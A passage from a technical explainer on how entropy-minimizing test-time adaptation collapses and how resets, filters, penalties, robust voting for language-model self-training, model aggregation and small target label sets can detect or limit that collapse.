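$$F'-4\beta\,[p(1-p)]^2,$$

where $F'$ is the slope of the drift $F$ and $p$ is the model's probability for one of the two answers. At $p=0.5$ this is $\tfrac18-\tfrac{\beta}{4}$, so a bonus above one half makes the shift shrink. The required bonus is smaller at every other level of confidence.

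As predicted, the bonus made the Transformer less likely to collapse onto one answer. Seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus, two of eight at $\beta=0.25$, and none of 24 at 0.5 or more. But at every setting, accuracy on new problems fell from 82% to near 50%, which is chance.

Ding attributes this to other directions in the weights that many problems share. One might push half the problems towards "plus" and the other half towards "minus", regardless of the correct answers. Moving along it keeps the answers balanced, so the bonus does not counteract it. In the initial network, the direction that pushes every problem towards the same answer had a strength of about 14,500. The next strongest had a strength of 5,100, while the average effect of a problem on itself was 94. Once the bonus had suppressed the strongest direction, others could dominate. The final answers were confident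 and balanced, but matched no simple feature of the digits more than 58% of the time.

The bonus did preserve accuracy in simulations with only one shared direction, so the failure comes from the variety of ways a real network can couple its problems. A large language model presumably has many more such ways than this Transformer. Ding also warns against using the bonus when the true answers are very unevenly distributed.

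Chen and colleagues instead try to prevent collapse by changing the network's structure. They insert a small adjustable layer before the classifier, minimize entropy on the predictions made with it, and penalize any difference from the predictions made without it. On snowy pictures, this kept the logits from growing rapidly and from all pointing the same way. However, the loss is also near its minimum when both sets of predictions confidently name the same class for every picture, because the entropy and the difference are then both close to zero. The protection must therefore come from the path that training takes.

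### Resets, filters and penalties

A periodic reset limits how long errors can accumulate. RDumb, the method that Press and colleagues proposed in 2023, restores the network's original weights after every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 pictures. Between resets it uses ETA, the form of entropy minimization that skips some pictures. EATA uses the same loss without resets, but adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values. Comparing the three shows what each restraint contributes:

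| Method | Older test, 750,000 pictures | Medium runs, 7.5 million pictures | Average over five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0% | 17.3% | 20.5% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% | 9.2% |
| ETA: filter only | 43.8% | 1.1% | 25.8% |
| EATA: filter and penalty | 41.8% | 35.4% | 35.5% |
| RDumb: filter and resets | 46.5% | 38.9% | 37.9% |

Resetting lowers accuracy somewhat because the network has to adapt again. On a tuning set, resetting every 125 updates gave 42.1% accuracy, against 46.7% for every 1,000 and 46.4% for every 2,000. The loss from resetting is small because ETA reaches its peak quickly. Press and colleagues chose the reset interval using labelled pictures with kinds of damage that the main tests did not include, so the method is not entirely label-free.

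Periodic resets do not help when adaptation harms the model within a single interval. On the hardest runs, a Swin transformer was 9.3% accurate without adaptation and 8.0% with RDumb. SAR resets when entropy becomes suspiciously low, so it can react sooner, but only to failures that lower entropy that far.

The filter in ETA and EATA has two parts. The first applies the same entropy limit as SAR ($H_0=2.76$ for 1,000 classes) and weights the remaining pictures by $e^{H_0-H}$, where $H$ is the prediction entropy. A picture with an entropy of 0.5 counts almost ten times as much as one just below the limit. The second skips pictures whose predictions resemble the running average of earlier ones. If a network has begun to predict "geyser" for every picture, that average shifts towards the geyser class, and further geyser predictions stop influencing training.

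Confident mistakes spread over several classes can pass both parts of the filter, and over a long run they apparently ruined ETA. When Press and colleagues raised the entropy limit from 40% to 70% of the maximum, EATA fell almost to chance on all the long runs, while RDumb did not. Chen and colleagues object to such filters because a threshold that suits one domain may not suit another, and because the remaining images can still lead the network to give the same answer every time.

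EATA's penalty lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on the older test but raised it by 34.3 points on the medium runs. EATA was less reliable on other networks. With one vision transformer, it reached 38.5% on the medium runs and 8.6% on the hard runs, while the unadapted network reached 42.0% and 22.0%. Making the penalty stronger did not stabilize EATA. With the same transformer, RDumb reached 50.2% on the medium runs and 23.8% on the hard runs.

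### Stopping early and searching less

Early stopping would avoid the later decline, but developers cannot tell from entropy when accuracy has peaked. They can fix the number of updates in advance, but a number that suits one network and shift may be too high or too low for another. A network that stops adapting also cannot follow further changes in the data, while one that is reset and starts adapting again can.

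In a hyperparameter search, the equivalent is to train fewer models. In the earlier example with a 0.1% collapse rate, stopping at 18 candidates instead of 1,000 raises expected accuracy from 26.0% to 63.4%. If no setting could collapse, stopping at 18 would lower it from 68.1% to 64.6%.

Searching a narrower range of settings excludes those most likely to ruin a network. Selection by soft neighborhood density worked well over a narrow range and badly over a wide one. The drawback is that the best setting may lie outside the range, and developers usually know what range is normal only from earlier labeled tasks.

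### More robust votes for language models

To keep a common wrong answer from winning the vote, Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, look for answers that remain common after the model becomes less sure of its favourite:

1. The model writes 16 solutions.
2. A temporary copy takes one training step that makes the tokens in those solutions less likely.
3. The copy writes 16 more solutions.
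4. Each answer gets a score of $2p_0p_1/(p_0+p_1)$, where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are its shares in the first and second sets.
5. The highest-scoring answer earns a reward of 1. The original majority answer earns 0.5 if it is different, and all others earn 0.

Suppose the wrong answer, 12, has 60% of the first set and the right answer, 15, has 40%. If the temporary step cuts 12 to 20% and leaves 15 with 45%, then 12 scores 0.30 and 15 wins with 0.42. If 12 keeps 50% and 15 has 40%, then 12 scores 0.55 and still beats 15, which scores 0.40.

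Du and colleagues trained three models on about 14,000 mathematics problems and averaged their accuracy over eight tests:

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Two-stage vote | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.3% | 27.8% | 31.4% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.0% | 46.4% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.9% | 50.2% | 50.9% | 53.5% |

The vote itself may explain little of the gain. Replacing it with an ordinary majority vote on Qwen3-8B-Base, with the rest of the method unchanged, lowered average accuracy on five of the tests only from 56.3% to 56.0%. Always using the copy's solutions for training, instead of only when the model was fairly consistent, lowered average accuracy to 53.4%. The method also has to generate a second set of solutions for every problem.

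Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if both sets favour the same wrong answer. They trained for two passes through the data, whereas He and colleagues' most stable majority-vote runs collapsed after about four. Du and colleagues' results therefore show better accuracy after moderate training, but they don't show that the two-stage vote prevents eventual collapse.

SCOPE, the method in *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), weights each vote by the model's average confidence over the steps of the solution, so two confident solutions can outvote three uncertain ones. It also divides the solutions into subgroups and runs a separate vote for each, using solutions drawn at random from the full set, so that different answers can earn a reward. With Qwen3-8B, SCOPE averaged 62.2% on four mathematics tests, against 58.2% for the ordinary majority vote. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,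 it did better on three tests but worse on MATH-500, at 61.7% against 62.9%.

Weighting answers by the model's confidence helps if the model is more confident when it is right. But if the model has become confident in a wrong answer, the weighting gives that answer even more influence.

### Evidence from outside the objective

Developers can reject any candidate whose source accuracy falls more than a few points below the source-only model's. As the earlier examples showed, this rule catches an ordinary constant classifier but misses a network that fails only on the webcam's pictures. It may also reject a useful model that is less accurate on the source but more accurate on the target.

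A second proxy can serve as a similar check if it fails in different ways from the first. For example, developers could select by entropy and then reject models whose predicted class shares are implausible. Using the second proxy only to reject candidates is safer than adding it to the score, which would make the search look for models that satisfy both proxies. No second label-free proxy can settle the case of the grey blurs, where identical pictures have different labels in different places. Rosenfeld and Garg's disagreement bound is another kind of useful check, because searching harder for a critic makes the bound's error estimate more cautious.

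Checks that wrongly reject good models can still be worthwhile. In the search over 1,000 settings, a check that rejects nine in ten collapsed models and no others has the same effect as the tenfold lower collapse rate considered earlier, which raised expected accuracy from 26.0% to 61.8%. Rejecting half the ordinary models at random would be like searching 500 settings instead of 1,000, which lowers the expected accuracy of the best-scoring ordinary model by only about half a percentage point. The loss is larger if the check tends to reject the most accurate models.

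Another option is to combine the models instead of choosing one. Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Parameter Choice Issues in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Aggregation*, add up the models' outputs with weights $c_j$ that minimize the estimated squared error on the target. If $f_j(x)$ is the output of model $j$ and $y$ is the correct label written as a vector with a single 1, the weights are

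$$c=G^{-1}g,\qquad G_{jk}=\mathbb E_{\text{target}}\big[f_j(x)\cdot f_k(x)\big],\qquad g_j=\mathbb E_{\text{target}}\big[y\cdot f_j(x)\big].$$

Dinu and colleagues estimate $G$ from unlabelled target images alone. Estimating $g$ requires labels, so they use the source labels and weight each source example by $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$, which is valid under covariate shift. They prove that, with enough data, the combined model's target error is at most twice that of the best possible combination.

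Suppose this method combines a fully confident network that is right on 80% of pictures with a collapsed one that always answers "cat". If there are ten equally common classes and the first network predicts each equally often, the weights are 0.80 and 0.02, so the collapsed network changes no answers. But suppose the second network answers "cat" only on webcam pictures and is perfect on the source, where the first network is 90% accurate. If reweighting the source examples does not change these source accuracies, the weights become 0.81 and 0.92, and the combination calls every webcam picture a cat. Assuming covariate shift is not enough to prevent this, because the source must also cover the kinds of pictures that the webcam takes.

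Running many models also takes more compute than running one. An equal average of a few top-scoring models would need less, but if the proxy gives collapsed models high scores, several of them may have collapsed.

### What target labels buy

A small number of target labels can catch failures that every label-free check misses. If a model's true accuracy is $a$, its measured accuracy on $n$ randomly chosen labelled pictures has a standard error of

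$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

For a model with 60% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is about 4.9 percentage points with 100 labels and 1.5 with 1,000. The 95% confidence interval is therefore roughly 50% to 70% with 100 labels and 57% to 63% with 1,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels.

Catching a collapsed model takes far fewer labels. If developers label 20 random pictures and accept a model only if it gets at least six right, a constant classifier with 10% accuracy passes about 1% of the time, and a model with 60% accuracy fails about 0.2% of the time. In the search over 1,000 settings, developers could go down the ranking and take the first model that passes. This would raise expected accuracy from 26.0% to about 68%, recovering nearly all the accuracy lost to collapse.

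Choosing between two working models takes more labels, but testing both on the same pictures helps. Let $b$ be the share of pictures that only the first model gets right and $c$ the share that only the second does. The difference in accuracy is $b-c$, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose the models are 65% and 60% accurate, with $b=8\%$ and $c=3\%$. Testing both on the same 100 pictures gives a standard error of 3.3 points for the difference in accuracy, compared with 6.8 points if each is tested on a separate sample of 100. The shared sample is more precise because some pictures are hard for both models, and these don't add noise to the comparison when both models see them.

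Developers can save further labels by skipping every picture on which the two models give the same answer, since those pictures cannot affect the difference in accuracy. If the models disagree on 15% of 1,000 pictures, 150 labels are enough for the full comparison, with a standard error of 1.0 point. These labels do not measure either model's overall accuracy, because they cover only the pictures on which the models disagree.

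### Why repeated selection wears labels out

Selecting models with target labels is also subject to the optimizer's curse. Suppose 1,000 models are all 60% accurate and their measurement errors are independent. The best would appear to be about 76% accurate on 100 labelled pictures, and about 65% accurate on 1,000. Real models share many mistakes, which usually reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it.

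Labels stop giving a reliable measure of accuracy sooner if each result influences the next model. Suppose 100 classifiers guess at random on 100 pictures, each labelled "cat" or "dog". The best classifier would get about 62% right by luck. A majority vote can score higher if the answers of every classifier that scored below 50% are reversed first. Each classifier that scored above 50% or was reversed matches the labels about four points more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. It gets about 79% of the pictures right, but would still be 50% accurate on new ones.

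Repeatedly adjusting and testing a model can have a similar effect, even though nobody would tune a model this way on purpose. Each time developers keep a change because it raised the measured accuracy, they fit the model a little more closely to the sample used to measure it. The exaggeration in measured accuracy grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log k}$ when developers only pick the best of $k$ fixed models, but in the voting example it grows at first with $\sqrt k$.

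The remedy is to set some labels aside and use them once, after the last decision. This leaves fewer labels for selection and for the final measurement. For a model with 60% accuracy, splitting 100 labels equally between the two raises the standard error of measured accuracy from 4.9 to 6.9 percentage points.
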